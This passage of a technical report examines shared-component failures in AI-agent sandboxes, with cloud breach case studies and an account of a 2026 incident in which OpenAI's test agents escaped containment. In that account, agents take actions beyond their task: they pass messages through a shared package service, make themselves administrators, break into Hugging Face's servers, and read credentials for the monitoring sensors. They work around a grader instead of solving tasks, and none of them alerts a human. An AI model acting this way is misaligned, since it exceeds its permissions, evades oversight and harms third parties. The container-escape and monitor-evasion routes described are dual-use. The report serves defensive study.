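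A third flaw became public that July. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that it allowed a malicious container to gain full root access to the host, and rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. The Hacker News (2025) describes it as a severe threat to managed AI cloud services. Providers often run several customers' containers on one GPU server, so one hostile customer could have reached the others' data and models. The container boundary and any monitor on such a server depended on the toolkit's start-up code, even if nobody had listed it as part of either. Providers had to install a fix. Security researchers found these flaws, and their reports describe what an attacker could have done.

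### Copy Fail and other kernel flaws of 2026

The clearest recent example of a flaw in a shared kernel defeating several kinds of layer is Copy Fail, which the security company Theori disclosed on April 29, 2026. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee, using AI-assisted analysis. The flaw had been in Linux since 2017. It let an unprivileged program change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file it was only allowed to read.

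The kernel keeps these copies in the page cache so that it does not have to fetch a file from disk every time. Im explains that namespaces separate containers' views of files but do not give each container its own page cache. Two containers that use the same base software can therefore read the same cached file. An attacker in one could alter code the other was about to load, even if the orchestrator's access rules gave the attacker no rights over the other container. Im also showed an escape to root on a server in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The escape relied on the shared copy of runc that the later change had brought back.

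Different kinds of defenses failed. Container image scanners and tools that compare files on disk with known fingerprints found nothing wrong, because the disk never changed. Approving a file's signature beforehand would not have helped, since the altered contents appeared in memory afterward. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) adds that neither Kubernetes' strictest standard security profile nor its default system-call filter blocked the call the exploit needed.

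Im lists only a few defenses that worked. A custom filter could block access to the kernel's cryptography interface, where the flaw was. gVisor and virtual machines also stopped the escape because they did not share the host's page cache with the attacker. Monitors that examine the memory of running programs could in principle detect the change, while those that watch for new processes could catch only what happened later. Fully fixing the flaw required a new kernel. Linux developers had merged the fix on April 1, but distributions were still releasing it when the flaw became public.

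Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers* reports a more encouraging result. Sean Rickerd, who works in marketing for the company, used Copy Fail to get root inside a container on Red Hat's OpenShift platform in under 30 seconds. He failed to reach the host because a user namespace, SELinux and restricted capabilities still limited him. The exploit's unusual system calls also stood out in kernel monitoring.

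The two results are compatible. Copy Fail changes cached files without inserting code into the kernel, so the kernel can keep enforcing its other rules and reporting events accurately. But Rickerd tried to escape with his new root powers, and he does not report trying Im's route through runc. His test is therefore good evidence that stricter settings stop some attacks, but much weaker evidence that they would have stopped Im's. He also warns that a container deployed by an administrator in the default namespace might have fared worse.

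Other flaws followed within weeks. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists Dirty Frag, Dirty Decrypt, PinTheft and CIFSwitch among them. At the end of June, the Linux distributor AlmaLinux (2026) warned of a flaw in network code that let an unprivileged user inside a container gain root access on the host. It affected only AlmaLinux 10 and its development version. GhostLock, which AlmaLinux announced in July, affected every release it supported and also worked from inside a container. OpenAI's agents also used a kernel flaw that month.

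This record makes it hard to give the kernel a fixed probability of failure, such as the 0.001 in the fault-tree example. A reliable exploit works on nearly every vulnerable host but on none that have the fix. The probability therefore depends mostly on whether an attacker learns of the flaw before the operator installs the fix. Copy Fail was in the kernel for about nine years, and each layer added to an affected host during that time ran on the same flawed code.

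### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Developers can reduce their dependence on the host's kernel by putting another kernel in front of it. gVisor does this with an ordinary program that imitates much of a Linux kernel. Amazon's Firecracker runs each workload in a microVM, a small virtual machine with only a few simulated devices.

gVisor and microVMs both reduce how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach, but neither removes that kernel from the trusted computing base. gVisor still makes its own system calls to the host, and a microVM still needs the host to provide memory, processor time and network access.

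Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured this on one server with five sandbox products. They ran the same short data-processing script in each and counted the kinds of system call that reached the host:

- The containers in Daytona used 62 kinds, and the traced runtime had no system-call filter by default.
- gVisor used 41, under a filter that permits 84.
- Firecracker, as the agent platform E2B packages it, used 13, under a filter that permits 55.

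A second test, covering 14 kernel features that attackers have used in past exploits or escapes, gave a less clear ranking. Code in gVisor could reach five of the features, code in E2B seven, and code in Daytona's containers 11. Code in the other two microVM products could reach 11 and 12. In a microVM, though, some of these features belong to the guest's own kernel, so reaching one of those does not put an attacker on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall, and they leave out attacks between customers, attacks on the orchestrator and leaks through the processor.

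They found that update policy mattered as much as design. Products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new version of their isolation software. E2B's default for self-hosting customers had used the same Firecracker build for 399 days. A microVM with an old, flawed monitor program may protect its host less well than a carefully maintained container.

The added isolation slows agents down, which matters more for some work than for other work. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection in a healthcare agent system, and 20 to 40 percent to sequential file reads. The connection delay is trivial compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that the model took to respond. The slower reads would matter more for a coding agent that reads thousands of files. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives Firecracker's start-up time as the low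 hundreds of milliseconds, which hardly affects an hour-long job but is several times longer than a 50-millisecond script takes to run. *Sandlock* (2026) uses that kind of script to argue for confining agents with the host kernel's own features. It aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, but its approach leaves the kernel fully shared.

| Sandbox | What it stops sharing | What it still shares | Reported cost |
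|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Views of files, processes and the network | The whole host kernel and the processor | Little once running |
| gVisor | Direct access to most host system calls | A smaller part of the host kernel, and the processor | 2–5 ms per connection; 20–40% on sequential reads |
| Firecracker microVM | The kernel that handles the agent's system calls | The hypervisor, host networking and the processor | Low hundreds of milliseconds to start |

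### Flaws in the hypervisor

Firecracker and many other virtual machines on Linux run on KVM, a hypervisor that is part of the host's kernel. A flaw in KVM can therefore defeat the boundary around every virtual machine on a server, along with any layers that run on the host.

Two such flaws became public in the summer of 2026. The first, Januscape, could give an untrusted virtual machine root access to its host on both Intel and AMD processors. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), and AlmaLinux was among the distributors that released repaired kernels. Zapscape followed in August, with a public demonstration. According to TuxCare, which sells kernel updates that need no restart, an attacker first needed root inside the virtual machine. That requirement is a weak barrier for coding agents, since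 developers often give them root there to install software.

PwnEscape also bypassed the virtual machine boundary, through a flaw in the host kernel's networking code, which handles packets that the virtual machine sends. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw in a contest run by the hosting company Vercel, which runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that code inside a microVM could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each packet. Yibelo demonstrated this on Vercel's live service. On his own machines, he also crashed a host and gained root on it. Vercel said that no contest report showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

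*SideKernel* (2026) argues that a microVM puts the host's kernel out of an agent's reach, so an attacker has to break the program that runs the virtual machine. PwnEscape is a counterexample for Linux hosts, because the agent's packets still reached the host's kernel. Vercel had warned that isolation requires both the microVM and the host's network controls to hold, and here both depended on the same kernel. The repair checks packets at five places in the networking code, and its author describes it as an extra layer of defense rather than a complete fix.

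The two demonstrations have different consequences. Reading memory can expose keys and tokens but leaves the host's rules in force, whereas root access can defeat all the layers on the machine.

### Flaws in the processor

Separate kernels on the same machine still share a processor. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will run next and executes them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches, which hold recently used data. An attacker can sometimes infer secrets from those traces by timing later operations.

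In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of flaws of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on most Intel processors of the time. Operating system developers responded by removing most kernel memory from each program's address map, which slowed programs that make many system calls. Spectre manipulates the processor's predictions so that another program, or the kernel, leaks its data. It affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and no single fix removed it. The Foreshadow flaws, disclosed later that year, let one virtual machine read another's data from a shared cache.

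More recent attacks exploit gaps in the repairs. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a virtual machine reads the memory of the host program that runs it. They reported reading 32 bytes per second on one generation of AMD processor, which is fast enough to copy a cryptographic key, though slow for a database. Linux developers responded by changing Linux to clear the processor's stored predictions before the host program resumes.

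Researchers at VU Amsterdam also combined two older flaws that year to extract a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud. The technique obtained no customer data on Amazon's servers, where the hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its address map.

These flaws usually let an attacker read data but not change it. In the example stack, the kernel would still enforce its rules and the filter would still check replies. But the attacker could learn the provider's key or the monitor's orchestrator token and use it to get around those layers. The monitor might record little, because the attack consists largely of calculations and time measurements, which need few system calls.

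Containers, gVisor and microVMs do not remove this dependence. Operators can install updates from processor makers and prevent different customers from using the same processor core at once, with some loss of speed or capacity. Running the agent on a dedicated physical machine keeps other customers off the processor, but the agent still shares it with any filter, monitor or credentials on that machine.

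## When the layers share a network, an orchestrator or credentials

A company can protect a filter or a monitor from a flaw in the agent's kernel by running the filter or monitor on another machine. But the machines usually still rely on common services to receive settings, find each other on a network and prove their identities. An attacker who controls one of those services, or copies a powerful enough key, can disable layers on many machines without attacking any of them directly.

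### The control plane

Cloud engineers divide a platform into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane runs customers' programs and stores their data. The control plane manages the data plane by creating and deleting workloads, setting the network rules between them and issuing their credentials. In Kubernetes, people and programs send requests to an API server. If the sender's credential permits the request, the server records the change and other components carry it out. Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster is called a node, and it runs containers in small groups called pods.

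In the example stack, someone with an administrator's credential for the control plane could weaken all four layers through ordinary requests:

- Verification: delete the rule that sends each job request to the checker. Jobs then start without a check.
- Execution constraint: start a job with a profile that permits every file and system call. The proxy's list of destinations survives only if the company manages it outside the orchestrator.
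- Output filter: restart the filter with settings that accept every reply.
- Runtime monitor: shut down the monitor, or revoke the token that it needs to stop a job.

Every layer still works correctly, with the kernel enforcing the profile it received and the filter applying its new settings, so an engineer who tested each one for software flaws would find nothing wrong. The changes are also harder to recognize as an attack than a kernel exploit, because administrators routinely make similar ones. The defenders' best evidence is the API server's log of who requested what, provided the attacker cannot edit it.

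Network location can also work like a credential. Engineers often let internal services accept requests without a password, because only trusted programs should be able to reach them. One network rule then protects all those services, and anyone who gets around it can use them all.

Much of the public evidence about such failures comes from cloud companies. Their customers, known as tenants, run code they choose on shared infrastructure, so a malicious tenant starts from much the same position as a misbehaving agent in a sandbox.

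### ChaosDB

Cosmos DB is a database service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In 2021 it came with a notebook, a web page where customers could run code to analyze their data. Microsoft ran each notebook in a container under an account with few privileges, and firewall rules blocked the container from reaching Azure's internal addresses. In *ChaosDB explained*, the cloud security company Wiz describes how its researchers got around these boundaries that August.

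The notebook ran code in one programming language as root, apparently by mistake. The firewall rules were inside the same container, where root could delete them, so a single error defeated both the account restriction and the network restriction. Wiz recommends enforcing such rules outside the container.

With the rules gone, the container could reach an Azure service that supplies virtual machines with settings and keys. The researchers expected two keys and received 25 certificates with their private keys. One certificate gave them access to the cluster manager, which does a similar job to Kubernetes and listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, including other customers'. That certificate also worked over the internet, in several regions. Microsoft had encrypted the primary keys, each of which gives full control of an account's databases, but another of the certificates decrypted them.

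Microsoft confirmed to Wiz that the problem affected several thousand customers. Many did not know they were exposed, because Microsoft had switched on the notebook feature automatically, according to Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code*.

Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) reports that neither third parties nor Wiz's researchers accessed any customer data. Wiz says it gained unauthorized access to customers' accounts. Both statements can be true if the researchers obtained working keys but did not use them to read other customers' data.

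Wiz reported the problem on August 12 and saw within two days that Microsoft had disabled the notebooks. Microsoft also revoked some of the internal credentials. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'*, Microsoft could not change customers' primary keys itself, so it emailed customers and advised them to do so. Any key an attacker had copied would have worked until the customer replaced it.

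### Azurescape

Azure Container Instances, a second Azure service, had a stronger boundary. It runs containers for customers who do not want to manage servers. Microsoft put many customers in each Kubernetes cluster but gave each customer's container its own virtual machine, so that someone who escaped a container would not find other customers' work on the same machine. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes how researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks still took over a whole cluster.

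The researchers escaped their container through the 2019 runc flaw because the service still used a version of runc from October 2016. The virtual machine then contained them, as Microsoft intended, and something, probably a firewall, blocked their connections to neighboring nodes. They also tried to exploit a known Kubernetes flaw but failed because Microsoft had copied the fix into its own software.

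The weak point was a service called the bridge, which passed on customers' requests to run commands in their own containers. The bridge attached its own access token to every request. The nodes accepted requests without a token, but this one allowed its holder to run commands in any pod in the cluster, including the API server's. A customer who controlled a node could therefore keep the token and use it to control everyone else's containers.

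The cluster Unit 42 examined had about 120 nodes and 100 customer pods, and each region had a few dozen clusters. About 37 percent of new containers went to Kubernetes clusters at the time, judging by several thousand test containers. The rest ran on a different system that the flaws did not affect.

Microsoft's first repair stopped the bridge from sending its token to nodes. Unit 42 then found another way to take over the cluster, because the bridge trusted an address that a node could alter. Microsoft then made the bridge check the address. Both attacks worked because one service had power over every customer's pods, and neither repair, as Unit 42 describes it, reduced that power.

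Microsoft's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) reports that the company found no unauthorized access to customer data. Microsoft notified customers whose containers had shared clusters with the researchers and advised them to revoke any privileged credentials they had placed on the service before August 31, 2021.

### Three AI platforms

AI platforms face a similar problem because model files in the popular pickle format can run code as soon as a server loads them. A company that hosts customers' models may therefore be running strangers' code. In 2024 Wiz published research on three such companies.

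Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, scanned pickle files and put warnings on those that looked dangerous, but still ran them because many users depended on the format. Wiz uploaded a malicious model and gained control of a pod in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. From the pod, the researchers could use an Amazon service to obtain the identity of the node running it. With that identity, they could list the cluster's pods and read secrets that would have let them move further through the cluster, potentially to other customers' models. Wiz calls the setting responsible a fairly common misconfiguration and recommends blocking pods' access to that Amazon service.

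Wiz also tested Spaces, where customers host AI applications. The environment that ran the applications was restrictive, and the researchers moved on to the separate environment that built them. There they found that many customers shared a registry of container images, and that any build could overwrite any image in it. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application before it started, and the restrictive environment would then have run the attacker's version.

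Hugging Face announced that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit and had more strictly separated the areas that run models. The announcement does not state how many customers were exposed or whether anyone else had used the flaws.

Replicate, which runs AI models for developers, had blocked its customers' pods from reaching the Kubernetes API server. Customers' code ran as root in its container, but the pod had no special privileges on the node and no credential for the cluster. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the boundary failed because the customer's container shared a network connection point with one of Replicate's own containers. That container had an open, unencrypted connection to a central request queue. The researchers never found the queue's password, but they had enough network privileges to insert commands into the connection after Replicate's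 container had logged in.

The queue held requests from many customers, so an attacker could have read their prompts and changed the answers they received. Wiz demonstrated this by redirecting a request from its own second account. Replicate fixed the problem within 24 hours by encrypting its internal traffic and removing network privileges from model containers, according to a summary of nickstenning's Replicate blog post, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. The company found no evidence of abuse.

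The business software company SAP had two controls on its AI Core service. An admission controller, which checks requests before Kubernetes carries them out, stopped customers from running containers as root. A proxy in each pod restricted network traffic. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the controller failed to block a setting that gave a customer's code the proxy's exemption from the network rules, so the flaw in the admission controller also defeated the network restrictions.

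Inside the network, several services assumed that anyone who could reach them was trustworthy:

- A log server revealed cloud keys that opened a large store of logs, some of them from customers' pods.
- Six shared file systems, at least some of them holding customers' code and training data, required no password.
- A server for installing software on the cluster accepted commands from anyone, and through it the researchers made themselves administrators.

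As administrators, the researchers could read customers' secrets, including keys to accounts with other cloud companies. An attacker could have used those keys outside SAP's service. The researchers also obtained keys that would have let an attacker alter SAP's own software images.

SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the relevant secrets in February 2024, but Wiz bypassed the patch 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs in May. Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised, but doesn't say how many customers were exposed. It argues that passwords and other protections on the internal services could have turned a complete takeover into a minor incident.

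### CosmosEscape

The largest recent case also involves Cosmos DB. In November 2025, four years after ChaosDB, Wiz reported new flaws that could have given an attacker full access to every database on the service. *CosmosEscape* describes the work, which Wiz did with help from an early version of its AI vulnerability researcher.

Cosmos DB accepts queries in several languages. For one of them, it turned each query into a program and ran it in a sandbox on a gateway that served many customers. The researchers escaped the sandbox and gained control of the gateway. Microsoft kept the customers' databases on separate clusters, but the gateway had to open them to answer queries. It did this using a signing key that could retrieve the primary key of any account in any region. Microsoft also used Cosmos DB for its own products, including Teams, Copilot and the identity service Entra ID, so their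 databases were potentially within reach.

The signing key also opened regional directories of accounts, which an attacker could have searched for a particular organization's databases.

After ChaosDB, Microsoft told customers that accounts with a virtual network or firewall had additional protection, according to Security Affairs' *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers*. Those measures did not stop CosmosEscape, because the gateway itself enforced the network isolation. An attacker who controlled the gateway would have had the key to a private database and a way around its network restrictions.

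Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours. It then removed the master key and strengthened authentication between its services, a change that did not reach all regions until July 2026. The company reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorized activity beyond the researchers' tests.

### Single flaws and chains

| Case | Intended boundaries | Shared component | Exposed | Abuse found | Repair |
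|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB (2021) | Limited account, container, firewall rules | Certificates and cluster manager | Several thousand customers | None | Notebooks disabled; customers advised to change keys |
| Azurescape (2021) | One virtual machine per customer | Bridge service and its token | About 100 customer pods in the cluster examined | None | No token sent to nodes; address checks |
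| Hugging Face (2024) | Pods and application sandboxes | Node identity and secrets; image registry | No published number | Not stated | Stricter separation |
| Replicate (2024) | Unprivileged pod, queue password | Pod network and request queue | All customers' prompts and results | None | Encrypted traffic; fewer network privileges |
| SAP AI Core (2024) | Admission controller, network proxy | Internal network and installation server | No published number | None | Fixes and new secrets |
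| CosmosEscape (2025) | Query sandbox, separate clusters, network isolation | Gateway and signing key | Every Cosmos DB database | None | Master key removed; stronger authentication |

The failure of Hugging Face's image registry came closest to requiring only one flaw. Hugging Face intentionally let customers run code during a build, so the registry's lack of access controls was enough to expose other customers' applications. The attack through the node's identity required nearly as few flaws. Replicate's failure required a combination of an unencrypted connection, a shared network and excessive privileges.

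The other four cases were chains of flaws, though some were shorter than they look. Wiz lists five flaws at SAP, but an attacker could do damage with the way around the network rule and any one of the exposed services. A fault tree would show this as an AND gate joining the network bypass to an OR gate over the services. The installation server alone was enough for a full takeover once the attacker was past the network rule. Adding another unprotected service to that network would have weakened the system, even if the service collected security logs.

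Azurescape combined an old container flaw with an overly powerful token, and CosmosEscape combined a sandbox flaw with an overly powerful key. ChaosDB took more steps but also depended on credentials that gave access to other customers' accounts. In each chain, the early steps gave the researchers control of only their own container, machine or network access, or of a gateway with no databases on it. The shared service or credential then extended that control to all the other customers.

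A later escape from Azure Container Instances shows what can happen without such a credential. In November 2021, after Microsoft had repaired Azurescape, the old runc flaw still let groompang escape from a container (*Azure Container Instances Escape (EN)*, 2022). This time the attack stopped at the virtual machine and did not reach other customers' resources. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because Microsoft's patch for the container flaw ended the search for a way to take over the cluster.

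In the beta-factor model from earlier, two layers can have a high β even when they run on separate machines with different kernels, because the same token configures both. An engineer estimating β would find that link in a list of every credential and what it permits, but not in a hardware inventory.

### Management and security software

Companies install some management and security software on nearly all their machines. This software often has high privileges and gets its updates from one supplier, so it can be a shared component even where everything else is separate.

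One example is Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), an agent that Azure installed on customers' Linux virtual machines when they switched on certain automation, diagnostics or log analysis services. CRN's *Four New Microsoft Azure Vulnerabilities Reported By Cyber Firm Wiz* explains that customers did not necessarily know it was there. In September 2021 Wiz disclosed four flaws in OMI under the name OMIGOD. According to Data Center Knowledge, attackers could use them to run code remotely with a single request and to gain root privileges. Wiz estimated that the flaws affected thousands of customers and millions of machines.

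A customer who added log analysis to detect intruders could have given them a new way in. An intruder with root could then have disabled the sandbox rules and altered the logs on the same machine. The virtual machines had the same flawed agent, even if they belonged to different companies and ran different applications.

Unlike the platform cases, OMIGOD quickly attracted attackers. Wiz's *"Secret" Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021) reported that by September 17, three days after the disclosure, botnets and criminals seeking to mine cryptocurrency were making widespread attempts to exploit it. John Bambenek of the security company NetEnrich told Data Center Knowledge that OMIGOD suited large-scale attacks better than ChaosDB because ChaosDB was more complicated to exploit. Microsoft announced automatic updates for some of its services, but other customers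 had to install the fix themselves.

Security software can also cause a common-cause failure without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Falcon, its monitoring software for Windows. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so when it read the file incorrectly, the whole machine crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

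CrowdStrike checked such files with a program before release, but a bug in the program let this one through. The company also sent the file to customers everywhere at once, instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could not start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike later fixed the checking program and began releasing these files in stages.

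A spare server did not help if it had received the same faulty file. In common-cause analysis, the file was the root cause, and the shared software and simultaneous release were the coupling factors. Releasing files in stages weakens the coupling even when the checker misses another bad file.

If an AI agent and its monitor ran on one Windows server, such a crash would stop both, and the agent could do no further harm. If the agent ran on Linux and only the monitor ran on Windows, the agent could continue without supervision. A company can prevent this by making the agent pause whenever the monitor stops responding, but the agent would then get no work done during every outage.

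### How representative the cases are

Failed attempts to break a boundary seldom make a good article or conference talk, so researchers mostly publish their successes. The published cases therefore show what can happen but not how often. Wiz's three successes against AI platforms would be alarming if it had tested three platforms, but much less so if it had tested thirty.

The choice of targets adds to the problem. Wiz had encountered Amazon's managed Kubernetes service so often that it had written a playbook of common misconfigurations, which it used at Hugging Face. An experienced team with a list of likely weaknesses will find more weaknesses than a random test would. Wiz also found five of the six breaches in the table, as well as OMIGOD. It sells cloud security products, which Hugging Face now uses. The providers' repairs are good evidence that the flaws were real, but one company's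 research is a poor guide to how common such flaws are across the industry.

Reports of successful attacks usually also describe some boundaries that held. Azure's virtual machines contained the escaped containers, and Replicate's pod could not contact the Kubernetes API server. Hugging Face's restrictions on running applications led the researchers to try somewhere else. These details appear only because another route worked, so they cannot show how many platforms withstood every attempt.

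The record may also understate the danger, since criminals and spies do not publish their methods. BetaNews reports that the ChaosDB weakness may have existed since 2019, which would have given attackers about two years to find it. Providers generally look for abuse in their own logs, and Unit 42 notes that a sophisticated attacker would have studied Azure's detection systems to avoid being caught. A report of no known abuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Intrusions do happen on these platforms. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, after an intrusion, the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

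## The AI evaluation incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had placed several layers of defense around the agents, but they got past most of the active layers by using one service that separate test runs shared.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report describes the company's systems, the agents' actions and the response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

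METR's account mostly covers July 7 to 13. Its terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the detailed evidence on both comes from OpenAI. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading, and could not rule out that the model misled it.

### The intended controls

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to try to attack a target program through one specific flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

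Each run had its own container with a command line and other ordinary tools. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Some runs had no permission to use the internet, while others could browse through WebCache, a service that applied central rules. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

The agents still needed to install software. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, so that the agents' containers would not contact public package sites directly. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies for later requests. It did for packages roughly what the egress proxy does in the example stack.

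Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. Agents could read from and write to Artifactory, and it could reach the internet. An agent with no permitted way to contact other agents or the outside world therefore had access to a service connected to both.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because they would have interfered with the ability it wanted to measure. Its monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The remaining defenses were the containers, the network rules, Artifactory's own access controls and the company's general security monitoring.

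### Warnings in May and June

The problems began in training runs, two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but left a file there. On May 12 an agent that was missing a data file wrote a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential let each agent read what the others had written without exploiting a flaw.

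On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact internet addresses for them, relying partly on information from this message board. The same day, agents in a run that allowed browsing went through WebCache instead. They used Hugging Face credentials already exposed online to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July intrusion, but it was a second case of a shared service carrying traffic that OpenAI had not intended.

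An OpenAI team noticed some of this at around the same time. It saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's importance.

On June 11, OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" experimental model with access to Artifactory, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model could read the messages that earlier models had left, and it apparently later led the attack on Hugging Face.

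On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw to become Artifactory administrators. They created accounts that would outlast the run and installed plugins that soon let them run commands on the service.

On June 27, a security monitoring tool detected a port scan in the research environment and raised an alert. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and determined that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

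The monitor had accurate information and reached the correct verdict, so the failure was in enforcement. OpenAI does not explain the decision. One possible reason is that port scans look normal during a test of hacking ability, in which case the test itself would help hide a real escape.

### The rebuild of July 5 and 6

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. An alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorized administrator account and the plugins. They took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

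A rebuilt version came online early on July 6. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

The earliest runs METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Roughly three hours later, agents had reached the public internet through Artifactory again.

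In common-cause analysis terms, OpenAI had removed a root cause and left the coupling factor in place. The known flaw and the shared credential were gone, but separate runs could still reach and write to one service that had its own internet access, so the agents needed only to find another flaw in that service.

The rebuild also erased the messages, but it could not undo what a model had already learned. OpenAI reports that the main model trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. A later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication, which probably made them more likely to think of a message board during the tests. The training and testing environments both depended on Artifactory, so a weakness in the training environment helped produce a model that was harder to contain during testing.

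### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 8, agents built a new message board out of directory names in Artifactory. OpenAI describes their requests as unauthenticated, so removing the shared credential had not prevented them. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

The next day an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. A second agent did the same and then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, even though the agent had root on that machine. The agent then got out through Artifactory, whose own traffic the controls allowed.

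The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and together they made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had quickly worked out how to generate the flags without completing the tasks, but they kept trying because they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the grader, and less to find answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

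On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On Saturday, July 11, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to extract secrets from a server that processed datasets. They then ran their own commands on such servers. In under 13 hours they went from one container to administrator or host-level access on several Kubernetes clusters.

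The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers for processing datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions in a campaign lasting roughly four and a half days.

Part of the route resembled Wiz's 2024 attack on Hugging Face, which used a node's identity to read secrets. An OpenAI agent also obtained a node's identity, but Hugging Face's cluster denied its requests for secrets and for a wider list of resources, so the limits on node identities may have become stricter since 2024. Another agent got around those limits with a credential from a compromised worker, which led to a secret for the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters.

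The agents' own restraint provided little protection. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to participate. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

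Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. It also replaced credentials, introduced stricter admission controls on its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### July 16 to July 20

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to Willison (2026), it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

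On July 13, agents took over Artifactory a second time. They ran code inside it and copied the key it used to sign access tokens, which let them create their own administrator credentials. Some of this material stayed in Artifactory storage that anyone in the environment could read. On July 19, agents from a different OpenAI model, in a separate run, found it and also made themselves administrators. Because the storage was shared, the two groups did not have to be active at the same time.

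OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory's roles at 12:03 UTC on July 19. About four hours later, agents that could run code in an Artifactory container used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to gain root on the host machine. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters. Willison reports that service accounts with excessive permissions helped them spread.

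Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud secrets store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials, but they could have used them to access part of the runtime monitor.

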